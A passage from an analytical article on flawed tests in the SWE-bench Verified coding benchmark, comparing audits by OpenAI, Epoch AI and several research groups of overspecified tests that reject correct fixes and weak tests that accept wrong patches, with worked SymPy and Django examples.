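A hidden test can also fail a correct fix by checking for additional work that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI calls these tests wide. A programmer who fails a narrow test has done the right work in a different way and might have passed by happening to choose the expected name, but passing a wide test requires a whole piece of work that the programmer was never asked to do.

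### The missing zero

OpenAI's example is the task sympy-18199, which concerns SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function. The function takes three whole numbers, a, n and p, and looks for a number x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. Such an x is called a root, and p is called the modulus. For example, `nthroot_mod(11, 4, 19)` returns the root 8, because 8⁴ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 19.

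The task's text is GitHub issue 18212, which reports that `nthroot_mod` misses the root 0. In the user's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, the function has to find an x whose fifth power is divisible by 17, because 17 × 17 is. Zero works, because 0⁵ is 0. No number from 1 to 16 does, because 17 is prime and can divide x⁵ only if it divides x, so the old code missed the only root.

Two lines near the start of the function would fix this:

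```python
if a % p == 0:
    return [0] if all_roots else 0
```

Here `a % p` is the remainder, and `all_roots` is an existing option that makes the function return a list of every root instead of only the smallest. These two lines fully resolve the issue for a prime modulus. A later version of SymPy contains almost the same lines, but always returns the list.

A model that wrote this fix would still score zero, because the pull request behind the task fixed three issues (17373, 17377 and 18212) and its tests cover all of them. The contributor's one-line summary of the change was that `nthroot_mod` "now supports composite moduli" (moduli that aren't prime). So the main work was a new feature, and the task describes only a small bug that the pull request also fixed.

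A small example shows how different the two jobs are. The call `nthroot_mod(1, 3, 14, True)` asks for every x whose cube leaves 1 when divided by 14. SymPy splits 14 into its prime factors, 2 and 7, and solves the problem for each. The first requires x to be odd, and the second requires x to leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7. The numbers below 14 that meet both conditions are 1, 9 and 11. For example, 9³ is 729, which is 52 × 14 + 1. The two-line fix doesn't help here. Its condition is false because 14 doesn't divide 1, so the function carries on as before.

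Repeated factors in the modulus make the feature harder to write. If the modulus is 3, the only x whose cube leaves a remainder of 1 is 1 itself. If it is 9, then 1, 4 and 7 all work. But no cube leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9, even though 4 and 1 leave the same remainder when divided by 3. A programmer therefore can't just solve the problem for 3 and reuse the answer for 9. In the later version of SymPy, the composite case takes about 45 lines of code.

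SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.6* (2020) list a later pull request (18274) by the same contributor that fixed `nthroot_mod` for prime powers such as 9. The reference solution apparently handled these cases incorrectly.

An engineer asked to restore a missing zero would have had little reason to make the function handle composite moduli. The later version's documentation describes p only as a positive integer, which includes 14, but the release notes also list pull request 18194, which made the function incompatible with composite moduli. That change must have come before the one that added support, so the code given to the model probably rejected composite moduli on purpose.

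OpenAI reports that in its runs, models often implemented the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The test rewards a model for adding an unrequested feature, which many maintainers would not welcome in a bug fix.

### Why the tests cover more than the issue

The contributor had good reason to combine the fixes, since all three changed the same function. The maintainers could review the new code once and could read all three issues.

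The benchmark's builders used every test change in the pull request, but the task text covers only the last of the three issues the pull request fixes. They checked that the gold patch passes the tests, but this couldn't reveal the mismatch because the gold patch fixes all three issues.

In *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He report a very similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. The pull request behind sphinx-10614, a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, closes three separate issues, but the model sees only one. They counted 12 tasks in which the pull request resolves several issues but the task text describes only one.

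A pull request that lists several issues can still make a fair task. In a task from another collection, the pull request listed four issues as fixed in mypy, a Python type checker. The issues were duplicates with the same cause, so properly fixing one would fix them all.

Mismatches are common in everyday development too. Wang, Xu and He ran their detector on 200 open pull requests from nine popular projects and commented on the 78 it flagged. Developers had replied to 17 of the comments and agreed with 16. Those who didn't reply may have agreed less often, but the replies suggest that the problem comes from how people normally work on software.

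### A template filter and two lazy integers

Django-13794 has a wide test even though the task text isn't missing a second bug report. Paroz, in *add filter is unable to concatenate strings with lazy string*, reported a problem with Django's page templates. A template is a web page with gaps for Django to fill in, and a filter changes a value before it goes into the gap. The `add` filter can join two pieces of text, but it failed if the second piece was a lazy string, which is text that Django doesn't work out until it is needed. Python raised an error because it couldn't join ordinary text to a lazy object, and the filter turned the error into an empty string.

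A programmer could fix this in the filter by converting the lazy string to ordinary text first. Django's developers instead gave lazy objects two new methods, `__add__` for when the object is on the left of Python's `+` sign and `__radd__` for when it is on the right. With these methods, `+` works on lazy objects anywhere in a program, including lazy numbers.

One of the hidden tests adds two lazy integers with `+`. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a fix inside the filter passes the filter's own tests but fails this one. The bug report doesn't mention integers or using `+` outside a template.

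Before the fix, Felisiak attached a much simpler test to the report in *Ticket #32208*. It ran an ordinary string and a lazy string through the filter in a template, and a fix inside the filter could have passed it. The integer test makes sense only once someone has decided to change the lazy objects.

This task is easier to defend than sympy-18199. The error message in the bug report shows that Python couldn't join the lazy object. An experienced engineer might prefer to fix that cause, since other code could run into it, and would then probably pass the test. But a fix in the filter also solves everything Paroz described, so the test is overspecified under Aggarwal and Hu's rule. OpenAI hasn't said whether this task was in its audit.

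### Mismatches across all 500 tasks

OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with, but Wang, Xu and He compared the issue with its paired pull request by hand for all 500 tasks. For each task, they gathered the issue and its discussion, the pull request's description, review comments and code changes, and links to related work. They noted each kind of mismatch and grouped their notes into patterns. A second author reviewed the resulting classification, and a third helped settle disagreements.

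They found a mismatch in 68 tasks, or 13.6%. Some tasks fit more than one pattern, so the counts below add up to 74.

| Pattern | Tasks | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | 30 | The merged change was incomplete or caused a new bug | The fix in sympy-13852 caused random test failures |
| Scope creep | 22 | The pull request does more than the issue asks | sphinx-10614 fixes three issues, and the text gives one |
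| Incomplete specification | 18 | People supplied or changed important details in later discussion | A maintainer had to ask for more information in sympy-20916 |
| Follow-up pull request | 3 | An earlier change had already done part of the work | django-12125 fixes what an earlier change left broken |
| Unspecified literal | 1 | The test requires exact text that the issue doesn't give | astropy-13033 requires one wording of an error message |

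The 13.6% does not measure how many tasks reject correct code. A follow-up pull request may make a task easier because some of the work is already done. A defective pull request can lead to an unfair test that expects the buggy result, or to a weak test that accepts an incomplete fix.

Scope creep is the pattern closest to OpenAI's wide tests. Wang, Xu and He found 22 cases in 500 tasks, whereas OpenAI found 26 tasks with wide tests among 138. The method may explain part of the difference, because *PAIChecker* starts with what people wrote about a change and then checks the code, so it could miss a test for extra behaviour that nobody mentioned. OpenAI may also have counted some tasks as wide that Wang, Xu and He classified as incomplete specification.

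The study's count of unspecified literals looks too low. It includes only astropy-13033, but django-16667 also seems to fit the definition, because its test requires the string "0-0-0", which the issue doesn't mention. The study is therefore much better evidence about mismatched pull requests than about narrow tests.

A comparison with SWE-Gym suggests that OpenAI's 2024 review removed many bad tasks. Wang, Xu and He found mismatches in 44.3% of the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, which had no comparable human screening. Scope creep affected 17.6% of those tasks, compared with 4.4% in SWE-bench Verified. Defective pull requests were about equally common in both, at 6.2% and 6.0%. A reviewer can find scope creep by comparing an issue with its tests, but that comparison doesn't show whether the project later had to repair the fix. The two collections draw on different projects, though, so screening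 may not explain the whole gap.

AI systems had more trouble with the mismatched tasks. Of the 500 tasks, 34 were solved by none of the 131 systems on the public leaderboard, and 14 of those 34 (41.2%) had a mismatch. Among tasks that more than 100 systems had solved, 5.7% had one. Mismatches may not have caused all of these failures, since a large change is both harder to write and more likely to include work the task didn't describe. Leaving out the 68 mismatched tasks raised the systems' scores by an average of 2.77 percentage points and changed the rank of 84 systems, mostly by one or two places.

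### Is the test or the description at fault?

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it renamed both of its main categories from the February audit. Narrow tests became "overly strict tests", and wide tests became "underspecified prompts". Under the new names, the fault in the first category is still in the test, but the fault in the second is in the description given to the model.

Both names can be right, because the tests check for more than the description asks, and changing either one can fix that. For sympy-18199, someone could make the task fair by removing the tests for composite moduli or by adding the two missing issues to the description. Removing the tests would leave a two-line bug fix, while adding the issues would leave a substantial exercise in number theory. Whether the tests or the description is at fault therefore depends on what the task was supposed to measure.

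SymPy's maintainers would probably blame the description, since they wanted all three fixes and the tests check for them. But the description is the only request the model receives, and the tests check for fixes it doesn't mention.

The same argument applies to narrow tests. Adding the names `get_annotation` and `infer_node` to the description of pylint-4551 would remove much of the task's unfairness, so its prompt is underspecified too. Aggarwal and Hu instead repaired tasks by having an AI model loosen the tests. They told it to empty any test that checked only behaviour not requested in the issue. They left adding the missing requirements to the description for future work.

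In February, OpenAI called a test narrow if it added requirements about how to write a fix, and wide if it added requirements about what the fix should do. Django-13794 fits both categories. Its integer test is wide because it checks behaviour the bug report doesn't describe, and narrow because it forces the programmer to change the lazy objects instead of the filter. OpenAI's reviewers had trouble with such distinctions in July, when their judgements overlapped with the categories chosen by its AI agents in 74% of cases.

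OpenAI also changed its definition of a wide test. In February, a test was wide if it checked functionality "that wasn't specified in the problem description". In July, OpenAI added the condition that a model couldn't reasonably infer the missing requirement. That condition would let a reviewer excuse the integer test in django-13794 by arguing that a good engineer would have fixed the lazy objects. Because the definitions differ, the shares OpenAI reported for this category in its two audits are not directly comparable.

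## What does 59.4% say about the whole benchmark?

OpenAI's engineers found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed, or 59.4%. Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks and some of those are probably flawed too.

### The other 362 tasks

If r is the share of flawed tasks among those 362, the benchmark contains 82 + 362r flawed tasks, and its overall flaw rate is (82 + 362r)/500.

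| Flaw rate among the 362 (r) | Flawed tasks in the benchmark | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 16.4% |
| 5% | 100 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 118 | 23.6% |
| 59.4% | 297 | 59.4% |

The true value of r is probably above zero, because a model can pass an unfair test if it happens to make the choice the test requires. Something similar happens in other benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) checked 15 question sets for badly written or wrongly marked questions. In four of them, including the maths set GSM8K, the share of bad questions was higher than the share that leading models got wrong, so the models must have received credit for some of the bad questions.

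But r is probably far below 59.4%, since o3 solved these 362 tasks consistently. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges rate the tests of all 500 tasks and compared the ratings with the results of 30 leading systems. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. Most of the 362 tasks are probably closer to the second group, so 5% to 10% seems a reasonable value for r. That would mean 100 to 118 flawed tasks in all. This is a rough guess, because OpenAI's engineers might not agree with the AI judges.

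The minimum of 16.4% also assumes that the engineers' verdicts were right. If one in ten was wrong, the minimum would fall to 74 tasks, or 14.8%.

### Why flawed tasks gather among failures

Correct code can fail an overspecified task but not a fair one, so a list of failed tasks will contain a higher proportion of flawed tasks than the whole benchmark does.

Aggarwal and Hu's results show how large this effect can be. Their judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks as overspecified. On average, the 30 leading systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the other 383. A typical system's failures therefore break down like this:

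- Flagged tasks: 117 × 69% ≈ 81 failures
- Other tasks: 383 × 12% ≈ 46 failures

About 64% of the failures are on flagged tasks, which make up only 23% of the benchmark. The published patches support the 64% figure, since the 30 systems produced 2,434 failed patches on flagged tasks, or about 81 per system.

The 64% is close to OpenAI's 59.4% but doesn't confirm it, because the flags are not OpenAI's labels. Without those labels, nobody outside the company can check how many of its 82 tasks are among the 117. The example shows only that when about a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are flawed, about 60% of the tasks a model fails can be flawed.

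Difficulty accounts for some of this. Harder tasks were more likely to be flagged, perhaps because a larger change gives the tests more details to check. But the systems did much worse on flagged tasks than on unflagged tasks that the 2024 reviewers had expected to take about as long.

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Flagged tasks solved | Other tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
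| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The systems solved flagged tasks in the quickest group less often than unflagged tasks in the slowest group.

The share of flawed tasks among failures also depends on how good the model is. GPT-4o scored 33.2% in 2024, so it failed about 334 tasks. Even if those included all 117 flagged tasks, they would make up only 35% of its failures. A much stronger hypothetical model that solved 98% of the unflagged tasks but only 31% of the flagged ones would fail about 8 unflagged tasks and 81 flagged ones, so flagged tasks would make up 91% of its failures. OpenAI would therefore probably have reported a different percentage for the same benchmark if it had chosen its tasks with a weaker or stronger model than o3.

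### Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%

Brand and Denain made their June 2025 estimate for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Like OpenAI, they started with failures, in their case the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 tasks would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. They then applied the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved, which raised their estimate to 10%.

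Brand and Denain counted a task as invalid if its issue was unclear or its tests were too restrictive. They judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound on the error rate. For example, they counted one task as an error because its issue reported a problem with negative hours, but its tests also checked negative minutes. Aggarwal and Hu would probably call that test fair, since they expect a competent fix to work for closely related inputs. Brand and Denain thought a looser standard could bring the rate closer to 5%.

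Brand and Denain's estimate was lower than OpenAI's minimum, even though their strict standard should have produced a high one. The gap comes from the share of checked tasks judged to be bad, which was 35% for Brand and Denain and 59.4% for OpenAI's engineers. The two pools of tasks were nearly the same size. Brand and Denain's upper figure of 10% is 50 tasks, which at an error rate of 35% implies a pool of about 143, compared with OpenAI's 138.

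Chance could explain part of that difference. If the 40 tasks were a random sample, the true rate in the pool they came from could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. The rest probably comes from how closely reviewers examined the tasks. OpenAI had at least six reviewers per task and may have shown them a model's attempt. Brand and Denain don't describe doing either.

They were also confident in the benchmark because, they argued, the projects' maintainers had vetted every task by merging the original fix. That argument now looks weak, since a merge doesn't show that the tests would accept a different fix.

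Brand and Denain's 10% includes no errors among the tasks that three or more of the five systems solved, so it is best compared with OpenAI's 16.4%, which also leaves out the tasks that the model solved reliably. If 5% of the tasks that three or more systems solved were flawed, Brand and Denain's total would rise to nearly 14%.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" without defining the term. The description below the label still gives the earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, so it is unclear whether Epoch AI has changed its estimate.

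### Common misreadings

The 59.4% applies to the tasks OpenAI audited, and the most common mistake is to apply it to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" are flawed, which would be 297 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only about 95 tasks, so it would have had to pass at least 200 flawed ones. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible.

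theorydelta, an online field guide, changed the unit as well, reporting "59.4% of test cases found flawed". OpenAI counted tasks, and one unfair test among dozens is enough to make a task flawed. It hasn't said what share of the individual tests were bad. The phrase "flawed test cases" in its own summary may have caused the confusion.

An explainer on the website CodeSOTA correctly limited the figure to a group of hard tasks but reversed the finding. It said the tests in 59.4% of these tasks wouldn't catch the intended bug, so a model could pass without fixing it. Such weak tests make scores too high, but OpenAI mainly found overspecified tests, which make scores too low.

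OpenAI used o3 to select the tasks, not the newer GPT-5.2. The announcement mentions GPT-5.2 often, but only in connection with contamination.

The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI reviewed, whereas the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI called broken in July 2026 is a share of the whole benchmark. In July, OpenAI used an automated filter to pick 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of these to be broken, which is 34.1% of the benchmark and 87% of the tasks they reviewed. For SWE-bench Verified, the comparable figures are 16.4% of the benchmark and 59.4% of the reviewed tasks, so Pro looks worse on both measures. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI chose the tasks in different ways and changed some of its definitions between the audits.

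### What one model's failures can show

Reviewing failures is an efficient way to find overspecified tests. If 20% of the benchmark is flawed, a random sample of 138 tasks would contain about 28 flawed ones, about a third of the number OpenAI found.

But 59.4% is not the share of o3's failures that were unfair, because a model's patch can be wrong even when the task is flawed. About one in ten of the failed patches on Aggarwal and Hu's flagged tasks also failed a regression test, a sign that the patch may have broken something that used to work.

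A model can also fail a task because of the computer running the tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Some of the tests need network access, for example. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in other runs, so those 11 aren't impossible. If OpenAI had similar trouble, some sound tasks could have entered the audit for reasons unrelated to o3's code. OpenAI hasn't said whether it removed such tasks first.

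Selecting tasks with a single model is another limitation. If o3 usually uses the function name or return value that a narrow test expects, it will pass the task and OpenAI won't review it, even if other models fail because they use a different one. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several models on benchmarks for code that describes computer chips, then looked for flaws in the tasks that the models commonly failed. This makes the selection depend less on one model, but it still misses unfair tests that all the models pass.

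Weak tests are even harder to find by auditing only the tasks that models failed. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) wrote extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests of 251 tasks. The new tests rejected about one in five patches that had previously passed, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but the size of the drop suggests that the tasks models solve need checking as well.

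If weak tests count as flaws, r could be much higher than 10%. If half of the 362 unreviewed tasks had a weak or overspecified test, the benchmark would contain 263 flawed tasks, or 52.6%. That is close to the misquoted figure, but many of these flaws would raise scores instead of lowering them. Anyone estimating r therefore needs to specify which kind of flaw they are counting.

*BioEVAL* (2026) tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions, then reviewed the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 of the 31 that every model had answered correctly. It withheld 21 questions from scoring because they needed to be removed or revised. OpenAI could have similarly checked some tasks that o3 always solved to see whether their tests were sound, though only a random sample of the 362 would give a direct estimate of r.

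## Do other checks of the same tasks agree?

Other researchers agree with OpenAI that many tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct code. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models judge all 500 tasks, and both models found overspecified tests in 117 of them. When the researchers loosened those tests and regraded failed patches, 61% passed.

Three other studies found the opposite error, in which wrong code passes the tests. Their estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 8% to 20%. OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding this kind of error.

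### Two AI judges

Aggarwal and Hu used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. They gave each model the issue and the hidden tests, but not the gold patch, and had it score the fail-to-pass tests on a scale they call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap.

| Score | What the tests check | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the issue describes | Clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that a cleared queue is empty |
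| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The issue reports bad rounding of 2.5, and the test also tries −2.5 |
| 3 | One valid result among several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires one exact wording |
| 4 | How the programmer wrote the fix | Saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects a question mark |

A score of 3 or 4 meant that at least one reasonable correct fix would fail, while 1 or 2 meant that all would pass. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task only if both judges gave it 3 or more.

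They checked the judges against tasks whose answers people had already settled. Their overspecified examples came from OpenAI's 2024 exclusions and from SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had since repaired. Their fair examples were Verified tasks where all three 2024 reviewers found no fault with the tests and at least 90% of the leading AI systems passed with noticeably different code. They wrote the judges' instructions using 138 of these tasks and kept the other 206 for a single final test.

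In that test, the judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). They flagged 65 of the 67 overspecified tasks from the original SWE-bench and 35 of the 45 from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 17 of the fair tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the pair.

These error rates probably understate how often the judges are wrong. The test used clear cases, as Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge, and a whole benchmark contains many borderline ones. The two judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.82 on the 206 tasks but 0.61 on all 500 Verified tasks. The 2024 ratings are also public, so the judges may have been trained on some of the answers, a possibility that Aggarwal and Hu don't list among their study's limitations.

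Of the 117 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 78 had a final score of 3 and 39 had a 4. Another 87 tasks drew an objection from only one judge, and the remaining 296 drew none. If the judges caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones, the benchmark would contain about 114 overspecified tasks, because 0.89 × 114 + 0.04 × 386 ≈ 117. The missed tasks and wrong flags would nearly cancel out, so the total could be about right even if some individual flags are wrong.

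This total is consistent with OpenAI's count of 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests, because the judges read all 500 tasks instead of 138 and applied a stricter standard.

### Grading failed patches again

The judges only read the tests, so Aggarwal and Hu also ran code to check the judges' verdicts. If a test is too strict, some of the patches it rejected should be correct and should pass without the unfair requirement.

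Aggarwal and Hu collected the failed patches that the 30 leading systems had published for the flagged tasks. They kept the 2,186 patches, from 108 tasks, that failed a fail-to-pass test but no regression test. Such patches made up about 90% of the failed patches on flagged tasks, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge had flagged. This means failed patches on flagged tasks were much less likely to have broken existing behavior.

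Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It had access to the issue, the gold patch and the judges' objections, but none of the patches being graded. Aggarwal and Hu told it to loosen the tests only where the issue left the behavior unspecified. They accepted an edit if the unpatched code still failed at least one fail-to-pass test, the gold patch still passed every test, and patches that had already solved the task still passed.

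In django-11790, for example, the edited test checks the length limit in the HTML instead of the number stored inside the widget. Of the 23 failed patches that were graded again, 22 passed.

Django-12308 has a different problem. A user wanted Django's admin pages to display a JSON field as valid JSON, a common text format for data, and suggested calling an existing function, `prepare_value`. The hidden test also included a value that JSON can't represent and required Django to fall back on Python's own notation. A patch that followed the user's suggestion stopped with an error on that value. When that case was removed from the test, all 20 patches that had failed passed.

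The model made acceptable edits for 93 of the 108 tasks. It classified the tests for the other 15 as matching the issue and left them unchanged, and Aggarwal and Hu counted every patch for those tasks as still failing. Even so, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches (61%) passed.

Loosening a fair test also lets more patches through, so this percentage means little without a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, this time requiring the model to loosen something. Of the 417 patches that had failed the original tests, 120 (29%) passed the loosened ones. Five tasks accounted for 96 of those 120. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these patches and found that in four of the five tasks they fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

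The model received the judges' objections only for the flagged tasks, so its instructions differed between the two groups. Aggarwal and Hu therefore ran both groups again without giving the model any objections, and let it decide whether the tests needed changing.

| Tasks | Instructions to the model | Tasks with usable edits | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Use the judges' objections | 93 | 61% |
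| 108 flagged | Decide without them | 82 | 49% |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 76 | 29% |
| 79 unflagged | Decide without objections | 0 | 0% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and the editor. When it left all 79 unflagged tasks unchanged, it was partly repeating its earlier judgment. The 29% comparison doesn't depend on the model's judgment in this way.

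Aggarwal and Hu used looser tests to regrade patches for the tasks that none of the 30 systems had solved. On the flagged tasks, 545 of 745 patches (73%) passed, compared with none of the 30 patches on the unflagged tasks, even when the model had to loosen something. This supports OpenAI's view that models were failing many of the remaining tasks because of the tests, though 30 patches is a small comparison group.

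### Why the gains are upper bounds

If every patch that passed the looser tests counted as a solution, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, and the best score would rise from 79.2% to 87.8%. The forced edits to unflagged tests would add only two to six tasks per system.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound on the credit that models lose to overspecified tests, mainly because a patch can pass the edited tests and still be wrong in the part they no longer check. They read only a small sample of the patches, so they don't know how often this happened.

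Their checks also didn't stop the model from loosening a test too much. In pylint-4661, the original test required the cache folder, but the edited one accepts almost any full path that includes pylint's name. It correctly accepts the folder named in the issue, and all 30 patches that had failed now pass. But it would also accept a patch that used `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue suggests using.

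A crude correction is to assume that 29% of the patches would have passed after any loosening, as in the forced comparison, and subtract them. That leaves 32% of the 2,186 patches, or about 23 tasks per system instead of 44. The true figure could be higher or lower than 23, because most of the 29% came from five unusual tasks.

The gains are an upper bound only for the tasks whose tests Aggarwal and Hu loosened. They gave no credit for the 15 flagged tasks whose tests the model did not change, or for the 87 tasks that only one judge had flagged. If some of those tests also reject correct code, the systems lost credit on those tasks too.

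### A wrong patch that passed

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example of a weak test from sympy-22714. SymPy's `evaluate(False)` setting leaves expressions as written instead of simplifying them. A user found that creating the point (1, 2) with this setting caused an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither is imaginary.

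SymPy checks for imaginary coordinates by taking the imaginary part of each number. For a real number that part is zero, which Python treats as false, so SymPy raises no error. With simplification off, SymPy returns an unevaluated expression instead of zero. Python treats that expression as true, so SymPy wrongly reports an imaginary coordinate. The gold patch fixes this by checking whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero.

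An AI system called CodeStory instead made SymPy skip the check whenever simplification is off. The user's example then works, but SymPy also accepts `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. SymPy should reject that point, as it does with the gold patch. CodeStory's patch still passes the benchmark's hidden tests because none of them tries a point that the check should reject.

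Wang and colleagues found this patch with PatchDiff, a tool that uses an AI model to write tests that give different results for the gold patch and another patch. They ran it on 877 passing patches from three AI systems and found that 260 behaved differently from the gold patch.

A difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

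One undecided case is matplotlib-25311, in which a user couldn't save a chart with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. CodeStory's patch lets the user save and reload the chart, but the reloaded chart has lost its link to the canvas it was drawn on. The gold patch keeps the link available. The user never mentioned the link, so CodeStory's patch might be incomplete or adequate. If the hidden tests had checked for the link, a reviewer could have called them overspecified. When an issue is unclear, it can be impossible to say whether a test is too lenient or too strict.

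### How many passing patches are wrong?

The studies give different answers, mainly because they decide in different ways what counts as wrong.

| Study | Passing patches checked | Wrong | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | The patch fails a test elsewhere in the project |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | About 11% | The same, plus an estimate from the 77 patches examined by hand |
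| Yao and colleagues | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | The patch fails a new test of something the issue requires |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) | The patch fails new tests written with the help of the gold patch |

The first figure depends least on judgement. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Wang and colleagues ran the projects' other tests, ignored failures that concerned only coding style, and found 68 patches that broke something the gold patch didn't.

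For the second figure, they assumed that 22 in 77 of the patches that behaved differently were wrong, or about 74 of the 260. Adding another 23 patches that had failed the projects' tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference brings the total to 97, or 11%. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, twice on each of the 500 tasks, and 805 of the 1,000 attempts passed. For each passing patch, an AI agent listed what the issue required and wrote tests for anything the patch might have missed. A failed test counted against the patch only if the gold patch passed it and a second agent agreed that the test was fair, based on what the issue required. Sixty-one patches failed this check, which lowered the model's score from 80.5% to 74.4%.

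The agent had at most three rounds to find a fault, so some of the other 744 patches may be wrong too. Yao and colleagues also audited four other coding benchmarks, and all four had a larger share of wrong passes than SWE-bench Verified.

Yu and colleagues' method, SWE-ABS, strengthens a task's tests before examining any system's patch. An AI model first writes tests for code that the original tests never ran. It then writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and more tests to catch them. For one task, django-10973, the new tests rejected 25 patches from leading systems.

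That example shows why the 19.8% is open to dispute. The issue asked for Django to pass a PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The 25 patches don't, so they fail if the password is the number 123456 instead of the text "123456". The original test tried only a text password. Yu and colleagues regard the missing conversion as a bug, but according to their summary, the issue didn't mention numeric passwords. A reviewer who considers a numeric password unreasonable would call the new test overspecified.

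They also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so these counts don't measure how often the new tests rejected a correct patch.

Yao and colleagues criticize SWE-ABS for using the gold patch to define correct behaviour, which can penalize choices the issue leaves open. They ran it on three other benchmarks, and their own audit agreed with only about half of its rejections. If the same were true of SWE-bench Verified, about 10% of passing patches would be wrong, which is close to the other estimates. This estimate is rough because the tasks were different and their audit makes mistakes too.

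Weak tests matter for OpenAI's audit because OpenAI used o3 to select its tasks. Yu and colleagues also checked a run in which o3, using a very simple scaffold, passed 292 tasks. The stronger tests rejected 73 of those patches, or a quarter. Some of the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out of its audit may be ones where o3 consistently writes the same wrong fix and the weak tests accept it.

### Why the two errors don't cancel

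Overspecified tests lower scores by rejecting correct patches, and weak tests raise them by accepting wrong ones. A system's true result is its reported number of solved tasks, minus the wrong patches that passed, plus the correct patches that failed. The errors cancel only if there are as many wrong patches that passed as correct patches that failed, which nothing guarantees.

Even the direction of the overall error is uncertain. By Aggarwal and Hu's count, overspecified tests lowered a typical leading system's score by up to nine points. Yao and colleagues estimate that weak tests added about six points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, while Yu and colleagues estimate that they added an average of 14.6 points to the leading systems' scores. Scores could therefore be about three points too low if the smaller estimate for weak tests is right, but would be at least five points too high if the larger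 one is.

The balance also differs between systems. Aggarwal and Hu graded patches from the same leaderboard as Yu and colleagues, so readers can compare their results for individual entries.

| System | Tasks solved as reported | Rejected by stronger tests | Added by looser tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE (June 2025) | 376 | 86 | 39 | 329 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 359 | 53 | 50 | 356 |

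The errors nearly cancel for OpenHands but lower TRAE's total by 47 tasks, which reverses the order of the two systems. The last column isn't a corrected score, because nobody ran the stronger tests on the patches that passed the looser tests, and some of those would probably fail. But the column shows that a ranking can be wrong even when one system's total is about right.

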